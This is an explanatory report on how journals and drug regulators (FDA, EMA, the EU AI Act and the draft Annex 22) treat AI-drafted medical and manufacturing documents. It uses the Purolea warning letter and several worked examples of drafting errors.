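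Shigeki Matsubara, a Japanese obstetrician, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2025) that some journals now openly allow AI writing without disclosure, and cites an editorial by Harlan Krumholz in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* entitled "Tools, not ghosts". There are good arguments for dropping the requirement. Readers can't tell from a label whether the text is right, and authors are responsible for it either way. If editors or reviewers think less of a paper because of the label, it penalizes only authors who are honest about using AI. This may do the most harm to researchers who use AI because English is not their first language, a use that ICMJE considers helpful.

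The case for disclosing AI use draws on the history of ghostwriting. Readers needed to know about a hidden writer because the writer's employer gained from a favourable article. A sponsor that chooses a model's sources and writes its prompts has the same interest. If a company's own platform drafted the discussion of the company's drug, readers have a reason to look harder at how the discussion covers side effects.

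Disclosure statements are more useful when they are specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "The authors used AI" now that such use is so common, and the statement could well prejudice them. They learn more from "The sponsor's software drafted the discussion, and two authors compared every reference with the original article", which shows where an error might be and who looked for it. If an editor at PNAS had known that Copilot formatted the references, they could have looked up a few before publication. Journals could ask for this level of detail but, like AAFP, exempt spelling and grammar, so that many authors who only want help with their English would have nothing to disclose.

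### When software writes the whole paper

In *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) describe a platform they built, data-to-paper, that takes a dataset and produces a finished article in about an hour. It leads ChatGPT through 17 steps, from choosing a hypothesis to writing and running the analysis code and writing each section. After each step, ordinary programs check the output, and at some steps a second instance of the model reviews it.

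First the researchers let the platform choose its own questions. It wrote ten papers, five from a US health survey and five from data on how members of Congress interact on Twitter. Eight had only minor flaws. Of the remaining two, one drew conclusions that its analysis could not support, and the other had a faulty analysis.

The researchers then gave the platform the data and research goals of two published studies, and ran each ten times. The first study asked whether a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit had affected treatment and outcomes. The analysis was right every time, but two of the ten papers misinterpreted the results. The second study compared ways of predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube, and required the platform to build several statistical models. With the full goal, nine out of ten runs failed. When the researchers asked for fewer models, the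 error rate fell to between 10% and 20%.

On the difficult task, the platform needed only two or three one-sentence human comments per run to produce accurate papers. These comments usually came at the coding stage, before there was any text to edit. The result calls for some caution because the researchers present only three such papers and could compare them with a published answer, which a company analysing a new trial would not have.

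The ChatGPT models in the experiment were trained on data up to September 2021, and current models would surely fail less often. The timing of the help still matters, because mistakes in the code, like the one that reversed Keane's result on eyesight, are hard to find once the text matches the tables.

Two of the platform's design choices would also help a company that drafts articles with AI. The platform took its references from an external citation database instead of generating them with the model, which guards against invented articles, though the researchers still found some poorly chosen or missing references. It could also link each number in the text to the line of code that produced it, so a reviewer can trace it in a few clicks.

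### Matsubara's objection

Matsubara mainly objects that AI writing spread before anyone had shown it to be safe. A new drug has to pass a first trial for safety before larger trials test whether it works, and a new operation goes from case reports to randomized trials. Matsubara argues that, by this standard, AI writing has not completed even the first step. Medicine sometimes allows an untested treatment in an emergency, but that exception doesn't apply to writing an article with a chatbot, because no one's life depends on it.

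Matsubara worries that AI could weaken people's ability to write, make medical articles increasingly alike, and create inequality between those who have the tools and those who don't. The greatest concern is for the next generation, who may barely learn to write on their own. Matsubara wants trials of AI writing, and only modest use until the results are available, but does not define "modest".

The obvious reply is that an author can correct a draft before anyone reads it, whereas a patient cannot take back a dose. If people check every statement and reference, it shouldn't matter how the first draft was produced. ICMJE's rules rest on much the same idea, as they permit AI and make authors responsible for reviewing the result. Some trials also exist, including a randomized trial by Devane and colleagues in which readers understood AI-assisted lay summaries, corrected by people, as well as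 they understood human-written ones.

The reply works for accuracy when the checking is good, though Topaz's missed reference shows that even an expert's check can fail. It does not address the worry about skill, which applies to researchers as much as to medical writers who no longer draft. If fewer researchers learn to write a discussion section themselves, the checks could get worse over the years while each article still carries a statement that its authors reviewed it.

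The comparison with drugs sets too high a standard, however. Matsubara acknowledges that the effect on how people think may take longer to appear than the decades a new treatment often needs, and journals cannot wait that long to decide what to allow. To test part of the concern sooner, researchers could randomly assign trainee writers to draft with or without AI for a year, then give both groups the same flawed manuscript and count the errors each group finds.

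## Drug submissions: what American and European regulators ask of AI drafting

Many medical journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but FDA and EMA have no comparable rule for drug sponsors. FDA's main guidance on AI does not cover most drafting. EMA asks for human review of AI-written product information but has published no specific guidance on using AI to write study reports. Both agencies hold sponsors responsible for what they submit, however they produced it.

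### FDA's exclusion for drafting

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A typical example is a model that predicts which trial participants will react badly to a drug. The guidance excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

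The clause can mean that drafting is harmless in general, or that it falls outside the guidance only when it cannot do harm. Tala Fakhouri, whom FDA named as a contact for the draft and who has since moved to the contract research organisation Parexel, seems to favour the first reading. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that she told a December 2025 conference that regulatory authoring is out of scope. She saw the difficult cases in running trials and making drugs, where a company's use of AI may never appear in an application but FDA can still inspect it. FDA's warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea came from an inspection of this kind.

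The wording better supports the narrower exclusion, because the condition would have no effect if drafting were always out of scope. FDA encourages sponsors to ask early if they are unsure. A summary can leave out a lot, so a cautious company should assume that the condition applies to drafting too.

The guidance is apparently still a draft. FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* described it as one in mid-2026, and Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, notes that more than a year had passed since comments closed in April 2025. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes nothing on AI drafting. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that the July update added a guideline on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical trials. The agenda covers only new and revised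 drafts, so it does not show whether FDA will finalize the 2025 text. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Both terms still appear on its website, so readers looking for updates may come across either.

### The seven steps

For a model within the guidance, FDA recommends that the sponsor take seven steps:

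1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the risk that the model's output will lead to a wrong and harmful decision.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

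The third step determines how much work the others require. In this step, FDA rates two factors separately and then combines them. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be.

In one FDA example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who can go home. The model's output alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. The model risk is also high, because an error could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction.

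In the other example, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high too. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

The sample measurement is useful because it doesn't depend on the camera. Human review of an AI draft is often less independent. A physician who reads the draft, finds it plausible and approves it adds little independent evidence. Going through the tables and noting the main findings before reading the draft makes the review more independent, closer to measuring the vials.

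In the fourth step, FDA asks for a description of the model's architecture, parameters and training data, as applicable. This would be awkward for drafting tools, because a sponsor that rents a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic has no access to most of this information. FDA says it may request little detail about low-risk models and much more about high-risk ones. Testing a drafting tool on old applications would be more informative than describing its architecture, because experts already know which findings the summaries should contain.

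### Three drafting tasks near the boundary

The clearest case for the exclusion is a writer who finishes a section and asks a model to shorten the sentences, since the writer has already chosen and interpreted the facts. But the edit can still introduce a new medical conclusion, for example by changing "An effect on the liver cannot be excluded" to "An effect on the liver is unlikely". The writer can catch such changes fairly easily by comparing the two versions line by line.

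Suppose an AI summarizes a toxicology study in which groups of eight dogs receive 5, 15 or 50 mg of a new drug per kilogram of body weight. Two dogs have tremors at 15 mg, and none do at 5 mg. The NOAEL, the highest dose with no observed harmful effect, is therefore 5 mg, but the summary gives it as 15 mg.

By one common method, a company divides the dog dose by 1.8 to convert it to a human dose, and then by 10 as a safety margin. For a volunteer who weighs 60 kg, the two figures lead to very different starting doses:

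- Correct NOAEL: 5 ÷ 1.8 ÷ 10 × 60 = about 17 mg
- Wrong NOAEL: 15 ÷ 1.8 ÷ 10 × 60 = 50 mg

The mistake in the summary doesn't affect the volunteer's dose if the company's toxicologist calculates it from the full study report, but if the clinical team takes the NOAEL from the summary, the draft affects patient safety and the exclusion no longer covers it. The guidance could therefore cover the same tool at one company but not at another. A company should decide how the summary will be used before it starts drafting, and the simplest safeguard is a rule that nobody may take a dose from the summary.

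**Choosing which safety findings to stress.** Suppose a model drafts the safety overview for the invented migraine drug and selects the side effects for the opening pages. The draft discusses nausea at length but lists the fainting cases, all in patients taking the drug, only in a table near the end. All the numbers are correct. The draft doesn't change the reliability of the trial's results, so it meets that part of FDA's condition. But if the reviewer gives fainting too little weight, the label may lack a warning for people who drive.

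FDA's reviewers have the full data and form their own view of a drug's risks, so they may notice risks that a summary plays down. They are more likely to do so in an application to sell a drug, which a large team studies for months. They have much less time with an IND application, because the trial can generally begin after 30 days unless FDA objects.

Choosing the findings is the riskiest of the three tasks, even though every statement in the resulting text may be true. It also fits FDA's framework quite well. The question would be which risks the overview should stress, and the context of use would state whether the model proposes a list or decides on one. A company that wants to stay within the exclusion should have its physicians choose the findings from the tables and let the model write them up.

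### EMA's rule for product information

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) directly addresses AI drafting only for product information, which includes the prescribing information for doctors and the leaflet in the box. EMA warns that language models are prone to "plausible but erroneous or incomplete output" and says companies should use AI for these texts "under close human supervision". The company's quality review must confirm that everything the model wrote is "both factually and syntactically correct" before a regulator sees the text.

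EMA's expectation goes further than FDA's draft. It applies to editing and translation as well as drafting, so a company that uses AI only to edit a leaflet must still supervise the tool. It also applies to AI that reviews product information, so a company cannot meet the expectation by having a second model check the first without human supervision.

In the migraine trial, dizziness affected 18 of 120 patients on the drug, or 15%. In European leaflets, a side effect is "very common" if it may affect more than 1 in 10 people and "common" if it may affect up to 1 in 10. An AI draft that lists dizziness as "common" therefore contains a factual error, which a reviewer can find by dividing 18 by 120.

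The standard is less clear about omissions. A leaflet can be factually and syntactically correct and still leave out a risk such as fainting. EMA recognizes that AI output may be incomplete, so a company should check for completeness as well as correctness. EMA also doesn't specify what close supervision involves, such as how many people should read the text or whether they need medical training.

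This passage doesn't mention study reports or application summaries. The paper's general principle covers them to some extent, because it makes sponsors and applicants responsible for ensuring that their models and data are fit for purpose and meet legal, scientific and regulatory standards. EMA also expects more scrutiny of systems that could affect patient safety or substantially influence a regulator's decision.

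EMA could usefully clarify whether its passage on clinical trials applies to AI drafting. The passage treats a model that helps with the "transformation, analysis or interpretation" of trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a late-stage trial, the sponsor must freeze such a model and describe it in the analysis plan before anyone learns which patients received the drug. Merck's platform drafts the efficacy results and conclusions of study reports, and writing a conclusion involves interpretation in the ordinary sense. EMA probably had statistical models in mind, since the passage is about inference from data. If it meant to include drafting, a company could not switch to a newer language model between the analysis plan and the report.

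### What the agencies agree on

The EMA and FDA issued ten joint principles on 14 January 2026 (Al-Faruque, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, 2026). EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies them to AI that generates or analyses evidence, and doesn't mention drafting. The principles are very general and include human-centric design, a clear context of use, documented data sources, and oversight in proportion to the risk.

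The most useful principle for medical writing is the eighth, on testing. It calls for assessment of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". For a drafting tool, that means the model and the people who correct its drafts. A test of the model alone, like Takeda and Weave's, shows how many errors reach the reviewers but not how many get past them. A company could follow this principle by putting known errors into a draft, giving it to its usual reviewers and counting the errors they miss.

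More detailed guidance is some way off. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked European regulators which uses of generative AI are acceptable in submissions and what transparency they expect. The regulators replied that they had no current position on these points, according to the meeting notes (EMA, 2026). They also warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because much depends on context.

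Companies told EMA in both 2024 and 2025 that they were using or exploring generative AI to draft submissions, according to the agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). The report doesn't name the tools, which are confidential. EMA aims to finish guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027, according to its June notes (EMA, 2026), but it had not yet published even the concept paper. The guidance may or may not cover drafting. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require EMA to produce guidance on AI in several areas.

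### Oversight in drug safety monitoring

Work on drug safety monitoring is a little further along. Companies must collect and assess reports of side effects for as long as a drug is on sale, and much of that work is writing and sorting case histories. In 2025 a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published a report on AI in this field. EMA contributed to the report, and EMA's February notes describe it as an important foundation for future guidance. A public consultation on EMA's own questions and answers should follow in spring 2027, and companies have asked for human oversight to be one of the topics.

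EMA also lists among its general guidance the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group that advised the European Commission. Those guidelines distinguish three levels of human oversight:

| Level | What the person can do | Example in drug safety |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Intervene in every decision | A physician reads each AI-written account of a death |
| Human-on-the-loop | Help to design the system and monitor it as it runs | A safety specialist checks a sample of the reports that software has sorted as not serious |
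| Human-in-command | Decide when and how to use the system, or not to use it | The head of drug safety stops using a tool that has missed serious cases |

Monitoring a sample can make sense when a company receives thousands of similar reports, provided a missed case will be found in some other way. It makes much less sense for clinical study reports, because a sponsor submits these one at a time and an omission in one will not show up in a sample of others. A person needs to review the whole text of each study report, and someone senior needs the authority to stop using the tool.

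### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is binding law, unlike EMA and FDA guidance, but it requires little of most companies that draft drug documents. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it.

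Most drafting tools are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a separate category covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Software that drafts a study report is in neither group. A company can still use Article 14 as a guide, because it is one of the few legal texts that mention automation bias as something an overseer should watch for.

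Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left most of the transparency duties unchanged. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* give the new dates.

| Duty | Applies from | Who is affected |
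|---|---|---|
| Label certain AI-written text for the public | 2 August 2026 | Companies that publish the text |
| Mark AI output in a machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones | Makers of drafting software |
| Meet the high-risk rules, for the uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 | Few or no drafting tools |
| Meet the high-risk rules, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Makers of products such as medical devices |

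Article 50, which sets out both transparency duties, has more bearing on medical writing. The labelling duty covers AI-written text that a company publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. A lay summary of a trial in the EU's public database seems to fit this description. The text doesn't need a label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company, such as the trial's sponsor, holds editorial responsibility for it.

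The exception sensibly encourages review, but Article 50 doesn't define how thorough the review has to be. A writer who skims a lay summary might claim the exception as readily as a team that tests the text with patients. Sponsors should keep a record of who reviewed the summary and against which documents, or they will find it hard to show that the exception applies.

The labelling duty doesn't seem to cover an application to a regulator, because the application is not a publication for the public. This is less certain for clinical reports, since EMA later publishes many of those it receives, but a sponsor that has reviewed a report and takes responsibility for it could probably still rely on the exception.

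The software maker is mainly responsible for the machine-readable mark. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as grammar checkers, are exempt. A drug company that builds its own drafting platform may count as the maker and have to add the mark itself.

### Should sponsors have to disclose AI drafting?

Neither FDA nor EMA currently requires sponsors to disclose that AI drafted part of a submission. Under FDA's draft guidance, sponsors would provide information about models that produce evidence, but they would not need to mention a drafting tool that falls within the guidance's exclusion. A sponsor that uses AI to write a study report can truthfully certify the application without disclosing this, as long as the people responsible for the certification have done their reviews.

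The best argument for disclosure is that it would help regulators notice when a model tends to leave out the same kind of finding, as AutoIND did with dose-formulation analysis. Each company using the model may think it has had an isolated lapse. Only the regulator, which receives applications from many companies, is in a position to notice the pattern, and it can't do so without knowing which tools they used. Disclosure would also help individual reviewers, who could spend less time on the grammar and more on comparing the summary with the patient listings.

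The main objections to disclosure in journals also apply to drug submissions: the sponsor is responsible either way, and a label might prejudice reviewers against a careful application. FDA doesn't ask whether a junior writer or an outside agency drafted a toxicology summary, although that may also affect its quality. European regulators have said they want to avoid administrative burdens that hold back responsible innovation.

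FDA's draft guidance describes an approach to AI in drug safety monitoring after approval that could be a possible compromise for drafting too. Companies generally don't submit documents about their monitoring processes, but keep them and show them to FDA on request, for example during an inspection. If regulators treated drafting the same way, sponsors would keep their drafting and review records, and a regulator that found a suspicious omission could ask for them.

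This would handle errors that a regulator has already noticed, but it wouldn't reveal a pattern across companies. Regulators could see one only if sponsors named the tool and disclosed at least the sections in which a model selected or interpreted findings. This request seems reasonable because it excludes spelling, formatting and translation, and a company that keeps proper records already has the information. Europe's machine-readable marks might eventually provide some of it, if they survive copying and editing.

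### Regulators' own use of language models

Sponsors have begun to ask the same question about regulators. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that FDA has given its staff a language model called Elsa, which can summarize and write reports, and that in December 2025 it announced AI agents for tasks including application reviews. FDA says more than 70% of its staff use Elsa voluntarily, but Nathan Brown, a lawyer who advises drug companies, told the conference that Eglovitch covered that the figure's meaning was unclear. Brown had also seen feedback from the agency that made so little sense that the reviewer might not have written it, and he advised sponsors to discuss the use of AI with FDA before a review begins. It has become harder to know whom to ask, because FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer both left in 2026, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA*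 reports that the acting commissioner is leaving too. European regulators also use such tools, including one from the Swedish agency that processes documents and answers regulatory questions, and EMA's *Artificial intelligence* refers to principles for staff who use language models. These tools could help a reviewer find the one listing that contradicts a summary. But if a reviewer reads only an AI summary of an AI-drafted overview, a finding played down in the overview may be missing from the summary, and the reviewer will have no reason to open the listing.

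## Manufacturing documents: an FDA warning letter and a draft European rule

Regulators have been more specific about using AI to draft manufacturing documents than about using it to draft drug applications. In April 2026, the FDA cited a small American manufacturer for failing to review documents it had created with AI. A draft European guideline would bar generative AI from the most sensitive manufacturing work. Both concern good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines, known in the United States as current good manufacturing practice (CGMP).

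Factory staff follow manufacturing documents step by step. A specification sets the limits an ingredient or product must meet, such as a range for its strength. A procedure gives instructions for a task, such as cleaning a tank. The master production record is the recipe for a batch, and staff fill in a copy each time they make one. A mistake in the recipe affects every batch until somebody notices it.

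### What FDA found at Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes an inspection on 28 to 30 October 2025. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. It also had not properly tested some ingredients for a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings around the world.

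The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA blacked out the name of the tool in the published letter.

The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, which is gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. To do this, a company typically makes several full-size batches under close observation and tests samples from each. The owner replied that the company hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent, in FDA's paraphrase, "never told you it was required".

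Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent the letter on 2 April 2026. Its unexpired products were still on the market, and FDA asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications.

### Two duties and two failings

FDA's findings on AI rest on two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, neither of which mentions AI. The first, 21 CFR 211.22, requires a drug plant's quality unit to approve or reject batches, review production records and make sure someone investigates any errors. Paragraph (c) also makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Purolea broke this rule by failing to review what the AI agents had written.

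The second, 21 CFR 211.100, requires written production procedures designed to ensure that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity its maker claims. The relevant departments must draft, review and approve these procedures, and the quality unit must also review and approve them. Staff must follow them, and record and justify any departure. Although the section doesn't contain the word "validation", FDA derives the duty to validate from the requirement that procedures be designed to ensure quality, and explains that duty in separate guidance. A beginner reading only the regulation could miss this, but a qualified quality manager would know it.

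Better review of the AI documents would have corrected the first failing but not necessarily the second. A reviewer can check every line of a mixing procedure against its sources and find no mistake, even though nobody has validated the process it describes. To find that gap, someone has to start from the legal requirements and check whether the company has met each one.

FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production, an authorized person in the quality unit must review any AI "output or recommendations", which covers advice as well as documents. If an employee asks a chatbot whether a test is necessary and the answer is no, the quality unit should check that answer before anyone skips the test. But the quality unit can't check a requirement that is missing from the chatbot's answers. FDA also recommended a qualified consultant and an audit of the entire operation, which would be a better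 way to find missing requirements.

In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for an engineering society, Hubmayr treats the case as an example of automation bias. That fits the owner's reliance on the agent for legal knowledge. It fits the documents less well, because FDA describes a company that did not do the review rather than a reviewer who missed something in a polished draft.

### How little the case shows about reviewed drafts

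The Purolea case is poor evidence about AI drafts that competent people have checked. The company's dirty premises and untested batches were serious violations in themselves, and its quality unit was also failing at work unrelated to AI, such as ensuring that someone reviewed batch records before the company released its products.

FDA doesn't identify a specific error in the AI-written documents either. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the material "completely inaccurate", but the letter doesn't go that far. Under 211.22(c), failing to review a procedure is a violation even if the procedure is correct. Richardson's broader reading is more convincing. FDA does not seem to object to AI drafting, and the problem at Purolea was that nobody knew enough about GMP to recognize bad advice.

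According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier FDA letters about AI dealt instead with whether an AI product was itself a medical device that FDA should regulate. Citeline's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter* reports that one went to Exer Labs, whose website promoted an app for screening and treating Parkinson's disease and tuberculosis. Another, described by Hogan Lovells, went to SeniorLife Technologies in August 2025 for selling, without authorization, an app that assessed the risk of falls and early Alzheimer's disease.

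NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts Purolea's letter as the fourth to mention AI. As of early December 2026, FDA appears to have issued no later letter about AI-written manufacturing documents. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), a review by a company that sells regulatory information, covered five FDA documents, including inspection reports as well as letters. In each document, AI was one of eight or nine observations, some of them more serious. FDA has not published a case in which AI drafting was the main problem at an otherwise sound factory.

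### AI drafting without a record

Better-run companies may also be using AI to write quality documents without controlling its use. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents*, the software vendor Qualio describes staff using general-purpose models for investigation reports and letters to regulators, with no policy or record. Qualio states this as fact in the title but calls it "probably" true in the summary, which gives no figures. It also has an interest in the claim being true. The claim is still plausible, because anyone with a browser can paste in notes and get back a tidy report.

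Qualio argues that the missing record exposes a company to more risk than the model's unreliability does. That may be true in an inspection, but a wrong instruction can harm patients whether or not the company kept a record of it.

Suppose a company makes a skin gel with 2% active ingredient in batches of 200 kg. Each batch needs 4 kg of pure ingredient, but the company's supply is 92% pure, so staff must weigh out 4 ÷ 0.92 = 4.35 kg. If a model drafts a new master production record and leaves out this correction, staff will weigh out 4 kg, which contains 3.68 kg of the active ingredient, and the gel will have 92% of its labelled strength.

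The company's specification allows 95% to 105%, so the laboratory should reject the batch. But suppose the model also drafted a new specification with limits of 90% to 110%, a range common for other products, so that the weak gel would pass. A reviewer who compared the two AI drafts would find that they agree, and must check the approved process and the old specification to see that both are wrong.

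Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) proposes a way to catch such mistakes. The article, by a quality specialist at Takeda and the head of a company called GxPilot, recommends that manufacturers decide which drafting tasks to permit and assemble the approved source documents before anyone uses the model. A specialist would then check the draft against those sources and what the site actually does, and the quality unit would approve it through the normal process. The company would keep the sources, the evidence of review and the approval history, but would not need to keep every informal prompt.

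For the gel, the source package would include the approved process with its purity correction. The specialist's knowledge of the site matters just as much, because a model can produce a sensible mixing instruction that requires equipment the factory doesn't have.

Lawyers and quality specialists disagree about whether the company should also validate the drafting tool itself. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) interprets FDA's position as requiring companies to validate AI for its purpose in GMP work, and cites the agency's draft guidance on AI. Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the guidance concerns whether a model is credible for a particular use, which is different from validating the system. The Purolea letter supports the less demanding view, because FDA required a person to review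 the output but did not ask for validation of the AI agent. Testing the tool on old procedures would still help reviewers learn which mistakes to expect.

### What the European draft would bar

European regulators propose to control the kind of model as well as its output. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of drug inspectorates, prepared *Annex 22* with EMA's inspectors. This six-page draft on AI would join the EU's GMP guidelines. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on it, along with revised rules on documents and computer systems. Drapeau notes that manufacturers who export to the EU are expected to meet its GMP standards wherever they operate, so the annex would matter to American factories too.

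Under the draft, an application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A machine-learning model is acceptable for critical use only if it is static, meaning that it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A camera system that rejects cracked vials can meet both conditions, since the same photograph will always get the same result.

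A language model is not deterministic in this sense, because the same prompt can produce two different procedures. The draft states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Vendors can make a model's output more repeatable by setting it to always pick the most probable next word, but the draft excludes all language models, including those with this setting.

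Repeatable output is useful because it makes a test of the system better evidence of how it will behave later. It doesn't make the system accurate, since a deterministic program that omitted the purity correction would repeat the error every time.

The draft allows generative AI in non-critical work if people with adequate qualifications and training are responsible for ensuring that its output suits the intended use, an arrangement it calls human-in-the-loop. Neither the draft nor FDA's letter specifies how the company should find out whether these people notice mistakes.

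### Is a drafted procedure critical?

The draft explains "critical" only with the phrase about direct impact, and its examples are models that predict or classify data. A company could argue that an AI-drafted procedure affects the product only indirectly, because people check and approve it before staff use it. Under that reading, a language model could draft any manufacturing document.

Clause 3.3 of the draft weakens this argument. It covers models that contribute to a human operator's decision, and the whole annex is written for critical applications, so a use can be critical even when a person makes the final decision. The master record for the gel also determines how much of the drug each patient gets, which an inspector could reasonably call a direct impact on quality.

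It would make more sense to ask what the document controls and what would catch a mistake in it. Pharmaceutical Technology suggests a lighter review for an internal training outline than for a master production record. In the gel example, a mistake in the recipe is less dangerous if people wrote the specification separately, because the laboratory will then catch the weak batches. It is more dangerous if one model drafted both. A chatbot that advises an operator whether to continue after a temperature alarm is surely critical, since nobody checks the answer before the operator acts on it.

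EMA could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving examples of documents that a model may draft and documents that it may not. If the current wording stays, a cautious company would have people write its master records and specifications, and let a model draft documents such as training outlines.

### Industry's objections and EMA's second thoughts

Respondents to the consultation objected mainly to banning a technology outright. EMA's Brendan Cuddy reported at an April 2026 conference that many wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is and what controls surround it (Paris, 2026, in *European GMP Regulations*). A model that drafts a procedure for expert review seems less risky than one that releases batches, but a ban based only on the type of model would treat them the same.

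Regulators could not simply delete the ban, however, because Drapeau shows that the draft's other controls fit language models badly.

| Control in the draft | Difficulty with a language model rented from a vendor |
|---|---|
| Test data that played no part in training | The manufacturer can't see the training data, so its test documents may have been among them |
| A record of the features behind each decision | The model's explanation is more generated text, and may not reflect how it reached the answer |
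| Confidence scores, with doubtful cases flagged | A statement can be highly probable as text and still be false |
| Control over changes to the model | The vendor may change the model without the manufacturer noticing |

A manufacturer could solve the last problem by running an open-weight model on its own servers and never updating it, but the other three would remain. These problems are a reason to write different controls for language models, though they are also a fair explanation of why the regulators left such models out.

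Clause 4.3 would also be hard to meet with any kind of model. It requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how often its own staff make mistakes. Drapeau writes that most manufacturers have never measured this. Takeda and Weave's study of application summaries also lacked a human baseline, because nobody scored a person's first draft.

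EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider whether "guardrails" could make generative AI acceptable. On the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails detect fabricated data and what human oversight is still necessary once they are in place. It also asked whether some critical decisions would be beyond any combination of guardrails and oversight.

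That last question matters most for patients, and the presenters who addressed it came largely from industry. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics, all led by speakers from drug-industry and professional associations. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. On the second day, its drafting group reviewed the contributions in private.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. EMA's inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final text by the end of the year, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. Drapeau expects the ban to soften, reasoning that regulators would be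 unlikely to spend two days on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to reconsider. EMA has said only that it is still considering the responses.

### Approving documents or restricting models

FDA's letter and the draft European annex differ partly because FDA was applying existing law to one company after an inspection, while the annex is meant to guide all manufacturers in advance. The two approaches can coexist, since European rules already require authorized people to approve manufacturing documents.

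Approval by a person works best for documents such as master production records. A company may use the same record for hundreds of batches, so it is worth spending many hours checking it, and the reviewer has approved sources to compare it with. The rule also applies whichever model the company uses, so it doesn't go out of date when a better one appears.

It works less well for a steady flow of small decisions. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, advised a European company whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each deviation (a departure from a procedure). The quality team approved every proposal. Months later, a review showed that no deviation at one site had ever been rated high-risk. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this one did packaging. When the model didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation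 low or medium, and some of those deviations should have been rated high.

Each classification had looked reasonable to the person approving it, and the mistake became visible only when someone compared months of results. A requirement for deterministic output would not have helped, because the tool was already making the same mistake consistently. Under clause 3.2 of the draft annex, companies should divide their test data into relevant groups, such as geographical sites. Testing by site would probably have exposed the problem before anyone used the tool there. The draft's testing requirements seem more valuable than its ban on a type of model.

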